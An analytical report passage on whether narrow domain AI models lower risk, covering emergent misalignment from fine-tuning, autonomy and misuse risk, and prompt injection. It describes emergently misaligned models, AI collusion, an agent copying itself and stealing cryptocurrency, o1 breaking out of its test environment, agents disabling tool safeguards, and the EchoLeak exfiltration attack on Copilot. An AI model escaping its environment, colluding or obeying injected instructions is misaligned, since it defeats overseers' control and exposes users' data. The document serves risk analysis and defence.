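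How often training on insecure code makes a model misaligned depends heavily on the questions asked and the model tested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the original team had picked to show the effect, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. After reproducing the effect in GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, twice each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned both times. Three others did so once, and seven never did.

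Bad advice has a stronger effect than bad code. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the same number of models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes similar results for GPT-4o after training on wrong advice in several fields, with subtly wrong answers causing slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Before that training, more than 95% of its answers were aligned.

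The broadest comparison is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions from the field of the training data. Their score is:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives users in 20% of cases before training and 60% after, the shift is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now misbehaves every time.

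| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

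The last column shows the average change in scores on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following. Most of the models behaved much worse but stayed about as capable. Ministral lost some ability, so part of its high score may reflect simple mistakes. Qwen3.8's near-zero score may be due to the low-rank training method, which left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility. Both could be right about the models they tested. Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent misalignment from insecure code only in models above 200 billion parameters, and Domingues and colleagues tested none above 70 billion.

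Ordinary domain data need not cause this damage. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same questions with good answers, and the shift was close to zero. The subject was the same in both cases, so the bad answers must have caused the damage. Researchers still dispute the mechanism. A popular explanation is that a model has already learned many characters from human writing, including malicious ones, and that training on harmful answers strengthens a malicious character on all subjects. Under this explanation, training on competent contracts would not have that effect.

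Ordinary fine-tuning can still do harm. Schreiber and Goldstein saw some loss of alignment even after training on secure code, and cite a study in which benign fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.5%. An insurer's old files could also contain many subtly wrong decisions.

Developers can lower the risk of misalignment by stopping training early or adding ordinary conversation to the training data. Stopping early avoided misalignment from insecure code in five of seven cases, while losing no more than a tenth of the intended skill, but it worked less well for bad medical advice. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on equal parts harmful advice and normal chat. Five showed negligible misalignment, and the sixth gave misaligned answers 18% of the time. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites evidence that some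 common remedies leave some bad behaviour that particular prompts can still trigger.

### A test for buyers

A buyer who wants to know whether a domain model is really narrow can give it work from outside its domain. A hospital could ask a medical model to fix software, plan a trip with online tools, solve mathematics problems and summarise a lease. It should give the same tasks to the base model and calculate how much ability the domain model has kept:

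share kept = (domain model's score − chance) / (base model's score − chance)

On a test with four options, guessing scores 25%. If the base model scores 65% and the domain model 45%, the domain model has kept half of the base model's ability, because it scores 20 points above guessing instead of 40. A model that kept almost none of that ability on any subject would be narrow.

Chen and colleagues have published enough scores to run a version of this test on Thomson, the legal model. The shares below are not adjusted for guessing.

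| Test | Qwen base | Thomson | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| General agent tasks | 85.5 | 89.1 | 104% |
| Instruction following | 85.6 | 91.4 | 107% |
| Reasoning | 66.6 | 68.4 | 103% |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 94.0 | 99% |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 91% |
| All nine general tests (average) | 73.5 | 76.7 | 104% |

By this measure, Thomson is slightly better than its base model at general agent tasks, so it is not a narrow model. A law firm that chose it to avoid having a general agent on its servers would have one anyway. However, about three-quarters of the net gain in the average score comes from a single test on long documents. Average scores can also hide gains and losses on individual examples, according to *HyperRepair* (2026), which is a good reason to look at each kind of task separately.

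Where possible, the buyer should test the model without the vendor's instructions, because these may hide an ability the model still has. If the model is open-weight, the buyer can also fine-tune it briefly on a few hundred tasks from outside the domain. If its score on such tasks jumps back towards the base model's, the specialised training had only hidden the ability. The buyer may also want to ask both the specialised and base models some questions about deception and harm, in case the domain data changed the model's behaviour more than the vendor intended.

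Some vendors, including those of the leading clinical tools, won't name their base model. A buyer then can't calculate what share of the base model's general abilities the product has kept, but can still test whether a product sold for medicine can write working software.

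## Would narrower systems lower autonomy risk?

A truly narrow system is probably easier to control than a general agent, because it lacks most of the skills it would need to evade its operators. This advantage can disappear when a company links several narrow systems together, and it hardly applies to models that specialise in writing software. Operators can also get much of the same protection by restricting a general model's access to tools and data.

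### The skills an agent would need

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three parts. Affordances are the actions open to a system, such as sending emails or moving a robot arm. Goal-directedness is a tendency to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it. They argue that an AI system must have all three to cause a loss of control, so removing any one would prevent most such disasters.

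Training a system on a narrow domain limits its intelligence. To escape its operators, an agent would probably have to plan far ahead, deceive people, persuade some of them to help and break into computers. A system that only predicts protein structures can do none of these things, even if it outperforms every human at that task. Bengio and colleagues therefore think that a narrow AI could be superhuman in a carefully chosen field and still be unable to escape human control by itself. They suggest that a safe general model with no goals of its own could generate the narrow AI's training data.

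The Singapore Consensus saw little risk of losing control of even an excellent self-driving car. Such a car could still kill people, and a faulty software update could make thousands of them crash on the same day. But the car cannot learn that its maker plans a recall, let alone prevent one.

Whether a narrow model lowers autonomy risk depends heavily on its field. Bengio and colleagues want to exclude expertise in persuasion and hacking, but some commercial fields consist largely of these skills. A model that negotiates insurance settlements gets better at persuasion, and one that tests software for security holes gets better at hacking. The argument also requires that the model lack other skills, but most fine-tuned domain models keep their general abilities.

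### Narrow jobs instead of narrow knowledge

Another approach is to limit a system's job and let its knowledge be as broad as the job requires. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that a large collection of AI services could eventually do everything people want from an all-purpose agent. Each service would have a bounded task, and some would coordinate others.

Drexler's main example is translation. A translation service receives a text and returns another, which completes its task. Deep knowledge of psychology, history or engineering might improve the translation, but long-term planning would not. Training the service for both quality and efficiency should discourage it from using computing power on anything else. He also wants to separate development from use. A finished service would not modify itself, so its developers could test a stable version thoroughly before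 releasing it.

Language models have made this proposal easier to carry out but less secure. One general model can now translate, summarise contracts and answer medical questions, so a company can create a new service by writing a page of instructions. The service then stays narrow only if the model follows those instructions, which language models often fail to do, or if the surrounding software restricts it.

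El-Mhamdi and colleagues put more weight on that software. They recommend dividing a complex system into modules and giving each one the fewest privileges it needs. A model that only classifies documents doesn't need access to the internet, the file system or a webcam. If someone hacks the module or it fails, the damage is limited to what its privileges allow. They also think specialised models are easier to defend, because varied training data makes malicious examples harder to spot and accepting very long inputs gives attackers more room to override a model's safeguards.

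A module with few privileges can still be dangerous if other parts of the system trust its output. For example, a language model may only be able to write replies to emails, but if another program sends those replies unchecked, an attacker can use the model to spread a spam worm from inbox to inbox.

Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, makes a broader version of this point in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. He argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its users and working procedures, and that no model is safe or unsafe in isolation. An unreliable weather model can be part of a safe aviation system because pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. A highly reliable face recognition model can do great harm if a government uses it to persecute people.

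Dobbe bases his case for simpler models on what engineers call the curse of flexibility. Physical materials limit what a bridge designer can attempt, but software has no such limits, so developers keep adding functions until nobody understands what the program should and must not do. He considers large generative models the extreme case. An engineer can write a complete list of forbidden outputs for a model that produces one of eight labels, but not for a general agent. This is a good argument about accidents in hospitals or aircraft. It applies to loss of control only indirectly, in that simpler models make unexpected behaviour easier to notice.

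### Would agents win anyway?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay from 2016, the writer Gwern argues that passive tools will lose to agents even if the tools are safer. Part of the argument is economic. If a person has to approve each step, the person soon becomes the slowest part of the process. A rule from computing called Amdahl's law gives the limit:

largest possible speed-up = 1 / share of the original time that people take

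If human checks take half of the time, faster software can at most double the speed of the whole process. People can also make the results worse. Gwern says that from about 2007, human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games of "advanced chess", in which humans play with the help of chess programs. Customers also generally want a result rather than advice on how to get it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of a book about the dangers of advanced AI, makes the same point and adds that AI companies build agents because users want them.

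Gwern also thinks agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data, experiments and tools learns more from the same effort. For example, an insurance model that can request a missing photograph should make better decisions than one that has to work with whatever arrives. Gwern offers a short proof that agents are never worse than tools, since an agent can always choose not to act and so behave exactly like a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when acting is unhelpful. It also measures only success at the assigned task, so it doesn't count the harm from an agent that pursues the wrong goal very well.

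The economic pressure for autonomy depends on the work. In high-speed trading, waiting for a human would be ruinous. An injury claim can take months because of medical reports and negotiations, so ten minutes of human review barely delays it. Drexler makes a similar distinction between tactical decisions, where speed can justify handing over control, and strategic ones, where the stakes are higher and people have time to evaluate advice. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to continue.

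Gwern's argument concerns autonomy, though, not breadth. Trading programs and self-driving cars are both narrow agents. If agents displace tools, they could be narrow agents with a few carefully chosen actions, which Bengio and colleagues think people might operate safely. To show that general agents will outcompete narrow ones, one also has to show that breadth gives them an advantage.

### One agent or a team?

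Several recent experiments compare a single agent with a team that divides the work. They provide only indirect evidence about narrow systems, because most of the teams consist of general language models in different roles.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these comparisons. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with the same tools and computing budget for single agents and teams. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On a planning game in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Using a team tended to reduce performance once a single agent could already do more than about 45% of the tasks.

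How agents are organised also affects how mistakes spread. Agents that worked separately and then pooled their results amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work. This is a safety argument for putting a checker, either a person or a program, between specialised systems.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why dividing up the work can hurt. Suppose Y is the right answer, C is everything a single agent can read, and M is the set of messages that members of a team write from C and pass to each other. Then:

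I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the documents it came from. If an agent reads a 30-page claim file and leaves the accident date out of its summary, a colleague who sees only the summary can't recover the date.

The inequality guarantees a single agent's advantage only if the agent makes perfect use of everything it reads, and real models miss details in long documents. Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require linking several facts. With 500 tokens of reasoning, single agents averaged 39% and the five team designs averaged 31% to 38%. Teams matched or beat single agents when the token limit was too low for useful reasoning. According to the theory, teams can also match single agents when a single agent handles a long text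 badly. The models tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer current, but the inequality holds for any model.

Vendors have an interest in these results. Google employees wrote much of the study by Kim and colleagues, and Google sells models and tools for building agents. Kim and colleagues also cite a report from Anthropic that agents use 15 times more tokens. Anthropic charges by the token, so it can earn more from a team than from one efficient agent. But Tran and Kiela cite Anthropic's own view that much of the apparent benefit of teams comes from the extra computing, a view that does little to promote clever team design.

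In a team of models, the most important one for autonomy risk is the orchestrator, which divides the task and assigns the parts. *OptAgent* (2026) tested 25 pairings of orchestrator and specialist models for managing buildings and found that accuracy depended mainly on the orchestrator. A strong orchestrator did nearly as well with small specialists as with large ones, while strong specialists couldn't make up for a weak orchestrator that gave them the wrong tasks. A company that replaces most of a general agent with narrow models may therefore still want a capable general model to plan and assign the work.

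The orchestrator does not need to be large. *Team of Thoughts* (2026) compared orchestrators on competition mathematics with a fixed budget, and a 20-billion-parameter model averaged 80% while a 235-billion-parameter model averaged 27%. In *SkillOrchestra* (2026), a system with an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator reached 84.3% accuracy for $72.70. With Gemini 3 Pro as the orchestrator and the same models and tools, accuracy was 78.9% and the cost was $1,729.30. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) reports similar savings, though its small orchestrator could call on large general models. However, *SwarmBench* (2026) found that larger models often gave better value on complex joint tasks, because weak orchestrators wasted money on repeated work.

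These savings benefit buyers but complicate the safety argument for narrow systems. If a small, cheap model can direct several specialist models, a company can assemble something close to a general agent without buying a frontier model to coordinate them.

### Narrow systems that add up to a general one

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that human-level general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this "patchwork AGI". Their example is a financial report that no agent in the group could produce alone. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts revenue and income from the filings, and a third runs code to analyse the trends. An orchestrator assigns the work and writes the summary.

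A single frontier agent can already write such a report, so the example illustrates the principle rather than a new ability. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, are also describing future networks. But their economic argument applies now. Frontier models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough, and this creates a market for specialised agents. Common protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, make these agents easier to connect. Buyers who prefer narrow models would therefore be encouraging the development of parts for a patchwork AGI, which is the opposite of the effect the safety argument relies on.

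A network could also become more capable without any of its members improving. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a better orchestrator might cause a sudden jump in capability by assigning tasks to the same agents more effectively. Developers can test a single model before they release it, but there is no equivalent point for testing a network that grows as companies connect their products. The researchers propose watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems in many fields that no member can solve alone. This would be a lot of work, since ten services have 45 possible pairs and a hundred have 4,950.

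Drexler sees the same arrangement as an advantage, because people can control how the parts communicate, how much computing power they get and whether they can change. He also argues that a system of services need not behave like one agent with one goal. Both views are plausible, but for different kinds of network. Engineers fix every connection in an insurer's pipeline in advance and can log each message. In an open market where agents find and hire other agents, there may be no one who designed the whole network or can see all of it. Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping such markets separate from the open internet and real financial systems, and having a person check outputs before they take effect in the real world.

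Collusion is another danger. According to Bengio and colleagues, two AI systems might cooperate against people if both could achieve their goals more easily that way, even if nobody had programmed them to. Narrow agents with complementary skills could also collude. For example, one might be able to find a security hole and another to persuade an employee to open a file. Collusion requires agents with goals of their own, so a weather model or a document classifier couldn't do it.

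Specialised products may also be less independent of each other than they look. Bengio and colleagues think copies of one system would be the most likely to collude, because they share the same goals. A legal model, an insurance model and a medical model could all be built from the same open-weight base, and all three might keep a tendency it had. Drexler thinks collusion is easy to disrupt. A company could make it harder by using models from different developers to check each other and by erasing their memories between tasks. Neither side has tested its view on systems as capable as the ones it describes.

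### Why software is different

A model that specialises in software counts as a domain model, but its skills are useful far beyond the profession that buys it because nearly every other field runs on software. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest judging a system's generality by the number of tasks that outside users can ask it to perform. By that measure, a coding agent is among the most general systems on sale, since a program can move money, control a factory or train another AI model.

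Coding ability is also close to the skills an agent would most need to escape. Bengio and colleagues describe how an agent with advanced hacking skills could copy itself to many computers, making it much harder to switch off, and then steal cryptocurrency to pay for what it needed. It could also take over the computer it runs on and change its own reward signal. A narrow medical model that acquired the same goals would have no obvious way to pursue them.

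A coding model's software skills can raise autonomy risk even if the model never misbehaves. If AI becomes as good as a laboratory's best researchers, the laboratory can run many copies at once and develop the next generation sooner. Leading laboratories already use their own models in this work. According to Bengio and colleagues, faster development could leave only a short time between AI that poses moderate risks and AI that poses severe ones.

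Bounded services still carry autonomy risk. Drexler expected AI research to speed up through many specialised tools, each automating part of the work, such as searching for better network designs or testing new components. No single tool would have to improve itself. He may be right that this makes dangerous self-modifying agents unnecessary, but he also lists easier development of dangerous general agents among the risks of his proposal.

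Any measure of safety progress based on sales of domain models should therefore exclude coding models. Buyers can't avoid the issue just by not buying coding models, since even Thomson, a legal model, kept most of its base model's coding ability.

### An insurance claim handled two ways

Suppose an insurer wants to automate small motor claims. It could give a general agent access to email, the web, the claims database and a tool for running code, let it pay up to $5,000, and tell it to settle claims quickly and fairly.

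Alternatively, the insurer could build a restricted pipeline. A classifier sorts the documents, and a second model copies the date, vehicle and damage into a form. Ordinary software checks the policy, and a claims model proposes an amount. An employee approves the amount before the payment software sends the money. None of the models can write to customers or use the internet.

| Failure | General agent | Restricted pipeline |
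|---|---|---|
| Pays or refuses the wrong claim | Yes | Yes, if the employee misses it |
| Repeats one mistake in thousands of claims | Yes | Yes, if employees approve without reading |
| Can't handle an unusual claim | Sometimes | Often |
| Obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's document | Could misuse any of its tools | Could put false details in the form |
| Sends private records outside the company | Yes | Not through the models |
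| Pressures customers to drop claims so that it can close them faster | Yes | No, it can't contact them |
| Finds a way around limits on its access | Possibly | Very unlikely |

The pipeline would not necessarily make fewer ordinary mistakes. If each of its three models were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right on only 86% of claims (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026) found a comparable trade-off in essay grading, where a team of specialised agents was better than a single agent at spotting very weak essays but no better on average ones, and needed four model calls per essay. The pipeline's advantage is in the last few rows of the table, which cover failures that could spread beyond the claim.

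The two designs differ in both ability and permissions. Changing one at a time separates their effects:

| | Broad ability | Narrow ability |
|---|---|---|
| **Wide permissions** | A general agent with email, code and payments. It could cause every failure listed above. | A claims model connected directly to the payment system. It could overpay thousands of people but couldn't hide it. |
| **Narrow permissions** | A general model that can only fill in the form. It couldn't pay anyone, but it could write a persuasive false reason for a payment. | The restricted pipeline. It could propose a wrong amount. |

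Permissions account for most of the difference in everyday failures. A general model with no email account can't pressure customers by email, and one with no network connection can't send their records elsewhere. The insurer could therefore keep its general model, remove most of its tools and gain much of the pipeline's safety without buying a domain model.

Narrow ability matters most when permissions fail to contain a model. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a test in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix tests that weren't working. A general model can discover that an engineer has left a connection open and work out how to use it, but a model trained only to estimate repair costs from damage reports would not.

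Limits on a model's abilities are also likely to last longer than limits on its access. A manager with a backlog of claims can give a general model access to the payment system in an afternoon, and the competitive pressure Gwern describes would encourage that. To give a single-task claims model the ability to negotiate with customers or write code, the insurer would have to train or buy another model.

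## Would narrower systems lower misuse risk?

Criminals could keep using general systems even if hospitals, insurers and law firms switched to narrower ones. A person who wants help with a crime will pick the most useful system they can get, and lawful buyers have little influence over which one that is. Buyers' choices matter more when an attacker tries to hijack the system they bought, because a hijacker can do less with a narrow system that has few permissions.

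### The attacker's choice

Autonomy risk might fall as companies run fewer general agents, since each one is another chance for something to go wrong. Misuse risk works differently because a misuser needs only one good system:

help for the misuser = largest value of (usefulness − obstacles) among the systems within reach

Suppose a misuser picks the model with the highest score, which is its usefulness minus obstacles such as price, safeguards and the risk of getting caught. On an invented scale, a hosted frontier model has a usefulness of 90 and obstacles of 50, so it scores 40. An open-weight model has a usefulness of 70 but obstacles of only 5, because anyone can strip out its safeguards and run it in private, so it scores 65. An insurance claims model scores 2. The misuser picks the open-weight model, and can still do so at the same score even if a thousand insurers move from the frontier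 model to the claims model.

People who misuse AI seem to value freedom from oversight as well as ability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers who use open-weight models for hacking can work entirely offline, where no provider can see them. But developers have also found attackers using their hosted models.

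Lawful buyers' switch to narrow models would lower misuse risk only if it also limited what misusers can use. A developer that lost customers might withdraw its general model or restrict access to it. It might also earn too little to train the next one, leaving misusers with a weaker model later than they would otherwise have. Some misusers might also depend on lawful buyers for access, for example because they work for one or have stolen an employee's password.

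Developers do restrict models, but not because demand is weak. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. It is a general model that is exceptionally good at finding unknown security flaws. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, calls this the first such decision by a major laboratory since OpenAI briefly held back GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic gave access only to vetted cybersecurity partners, yet reports of unauthorised use appeared within days.

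Once a developer restricts a model in this way, the number of lawful customers starts to matter, because each one is a possible way in. If each customer has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, and these chances are independent, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

Here n is the number of customers. With 100 customers the chance is 63%, and with 50 it is 39%. Buyers who didn't use the restricted model would therefore lower the risk somewhat, but not for a model that anyone can sign up for.

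Restriction also works only for models the developer hosts. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. When outsiders found in 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and that it encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the copies. Casper and colleagues also cite estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. So even if every hosted frontier model disappeared, misusers would probably lose about a year of progress at most, though a year could still be very useful to people repairing software.

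### When the narrow system is the hazard

Some narrow systems are dangerous because of the field they cover. A drug-discovery program poses almost no autonomy risk, but someone could use the same knowledge that helps it find safe medicines to develop poisons.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes how a small company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, tested whether its own drug discovery software could be misused. A conference on chemical and biological weapons had invited the company to speak about misuse. "The thought had never previously struck us," the researchers wrote. They reversed the software's usual preference for harmless molecules, and within hours it had proposed 40,000 highly toxic ones, including a known type of chemical weapon and new molecules that appeared even more toxic (King's College London, *Artificial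 intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*, 2022).

Nobody made any of the molecules, and the toxicity predictions may be wrong. An attacker would also have to produce the substance, which takes materials and skill that the software doesn't supply. The demonstration still seriously weakens the idea that narrow systems are safe, because the company needed neither a general model nor much time.

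Protein design software poses a similar problem. Researchers who want to make a designed protein usually order the DNA for it from a specialised company, which screens orders for dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that screening tools could not reliably detect altered versions of harmful proteins designed with open-source software. The team then developed patches that greatly improved detection. Four commercial DNA companies took part, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the work.

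A follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, gave four patched screening tools a harder test and confirmed that they were effective, though two first needed a further upgrade. The researchers still want new screening methods because design software keeps improving. Screening has an advantage over buyers' choices as a way to limit misuse, because an attacker can choose among many AI models but may have to get the DNA from one of far fewer suppliers. In the United States, screening was still voluntary in early 2026, when two senators introduced a bill to require it.

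Wider assessments suggest that a substantial minority of biological AI tools are worrying. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier review of 57 leading tools, which rated 13 "Red" for high concern and 15 "Amber", meaning they need a closer look. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 8 of the 13 high-concern tools (61.5%) were fully open source. It also cites a survey of 375 biological tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

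*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) also reports that the review found no correlation between how dangerous a tool was and how easily people could get it, so developers were not generally restricting the more dangerous tools more tightly. Leaving dangerous data out of training offers some protection, but the paper describes a study in which researchers partly restored what the developers of one genomic model had left out.

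The size of the danger is uncertain, partly because no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in a laboratory. Software that predicts a protein's shape is much less worrying than software that designs whole genomes, and even a new organism that works may be unable to cause disease.

Most buyers of narrow systems, such as insurers that commission claims models, do not add to the supply of protein-design tools, but a drug company that pays for a better biology model might. Amgen and Moderna are among the first users of GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI offers it only through a programme for trusted customers. Specialisation may make such restrictions easier, because the seller of a drug-discovery model has a fairly clear idea of who its customers should be.

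### Language models and design tools together

Language models and biological design tools help a misuser in different ways, a distinction Sandbrink (2023) drew in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*. A language model can explain the science, help plan the work and suggest why an experiment failed, so it mainly helps people with little expertise. A design tool proposes biological molecules or sequences, including some that an expert might never have found. Sandbrink worried most about the two combined, which could make biological agents more harmful and put them within reach of more people.

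The evidence that language models help people is strongest for work at a computer. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although novices with access made modestly more progress on some steps. In a 2026 study of eight sets of digital tasks, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. According to another analysis, such studies understate the risk because practical laboratory skill is less of an obstacle than most people assume. The models in the laboratory study are also more than a year old, so its result may not hold for current ones.

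According to Chan and colleagues, people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. This helps explain why combining general agents with biological design tools matters. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says that many design tools are hard to use. A user has to choose the right tool, prepare the data, write code and interpret technical output. A general agent can help with all of these steps.

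*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents built on language models and found that they could carry out the first steps of choosing and operating biological tools on their own. The study did not establish whether the agents could produce good designs, and it recommends testing that next. The Frontier Model Forum cites experiments suggesting that safeguards inside a single tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them.

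For a misuser, narrow tools and general agents are complements. A better design tool makes a general agent more useful, and a better agent lets more people operate the tool. If general agents remain available while companies release more powerful design tools, misuse risk could rise even if most companies stop buying general agents. The same reasoning gives some support to limits on general agents, because many people who might misuse a design tool would struggle to operate it without an agent.

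### Who can watch for misuse

A move to domain models can also affect who can notice misuse. A developer that hosts its own model can check who its customers are, look for suspicious patterns, block accounts and fix the model for everyone at once. Casper and colleagues explain that nobody can do this centrally for an open-weight model, and that users can easily switch off any filter that comes with it.

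Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Some of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. They acknowledge that after a release, developers can't monitor use, detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. If the developer later finds a flaw, its correction reaches only users who choose to install it.

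How much oversight a buyer gives up depends on who runs the domain model:

| Arrangement | Who can watch for misuse | Who can repair or withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|
| General model hosted by its developer | Developer and buyer | Developer |
| Domain product that uses a hosted general model | Vendor, buyer and, in part, the developer | Vendor or developer |
| Domain model hosted by its vendor | Vendor and buyer | Vendor |
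| Domain model on the buyer's own machines | Buyer | Buyer, for its own copy |

Only the last arrangement removes all outside oversight, and it is the one that appeals to firms with confidential records, such as the insurer that kept its warranty claims in-house. Losing that oversight may not matter much at such firms, because the users are employees and their employer may know more about them than an AI company does. A firm that records every request and checks the records could be better than an AI company at catching a dishonest claims handler, though a small clinic that never looks at its model's logs would be worse at catching misuse.

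An insurer's private copy of an open-weight model gives outsiders little, because they can download the base model themselves. Demand for domain models would matter more if it led developers to release more powerful base models. Thomson Reuters and Harvey benefit from such releases, but a free download brings the developer no direct income. Teran reports that Alibaba, whose Qwen model Thomson Reuters used, may be moving towards closed releases to make more money. It's therefore unclear whether legal and medical buyers have much effect on the supply of open-weight models.

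Running the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger from these models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. They omit loss of control from their list because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This is another reason to judge misuse and autonomy separately.

### Safeguards after fine-tuning

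Training a model for a profession can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the developer doesn't intend this. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, provides a fair comparison because it includes two medical models and the general Qwen models they came from. The test pressures a model over several turns of conversation, and a higher score means safer answers.

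| Size | General Qwen3 | Medical version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 5.60 | 4.50 | −1.10 |
| 32 billion parameters | 6.40 | 4.85 | −1.55 |

The larger model started out safer but lost more of that safety, so in this case its extra size did not protect it. Both medical versions came from the II-Medical series, and another developer's training might have had a different effect.

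*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) covers a wider range of medical models and finds no significant overall gain in safety from medical training. UltraMedical became consistently safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. The effect on MedGemma depended on its size. The researchers think models became less safe because developers train them to answer clinical questions as asked, which may make them less likely to refuse. UltraMedical's result suggests that developers can preserve safety if they set out to.

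These losses matter most when the public can use the model. A hospital that puts a medical chatbot on its website may be giving the public a system with weaker safeguards than the general model it replaced. The losses matter much less when a determined misuser has a copy of the weights, because that person would remove the safeguards anyway. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model.

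Removing a model's safeguards does little to help someone misuse it if the model never learned the dangerous material. For example, a classifier that sorts letters is useless to someone planning a cyberattack. However, most domain models keep much of what their base models learned.

### Hijacked assistants

The attacker's-choice argument doesn't apply when the attacker wants something only one company has, such as its customers' records, because the attacker then has to deal with whichever AI system that company installed. One method of attack is prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the system will read, such as an email or a web page. The system may then follow those instructions as if they came from its user.

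A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, shows how this can happen. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes it as the first real-world case in which an attacker could use prompt injection against a commercial language model system without the victim clicking on anything. The attacker was an outsider with no access to Copilot, but Copilot could read an employee's email and every file the employee could open.

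The attack began with an email to an employee that contained hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot for sensitive information, the assistant could draw on both that email and the company's private files. The instructions led it to include private data in its answer in a form that the employee's own software would send to the attacker. The attack got past several Microsoft defences, including a classifier to detect prompt injection and a filter on the assistant's output.

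An insurer that used only a restricted claims model would have much less to lose. The amount at stake depends on what a hijacked system can reach as well as on how easy it is to fool:

expected loss per attempt = chance of success × number of documents within reach

Suppose an attack on a general assistant succeeds 1% of the time and the assistant can read 50,000 documents. The expected loss is 500 documents. The same attack might succeed 20% of the time against a claims model with weaker safeguards, but if that model can read only the ten documents in one claim, the expected loss is two. If the model also cannot send documents outside the company, the attacker gets none of them, though a hidden instruction could still make the model propose the wrong payment.

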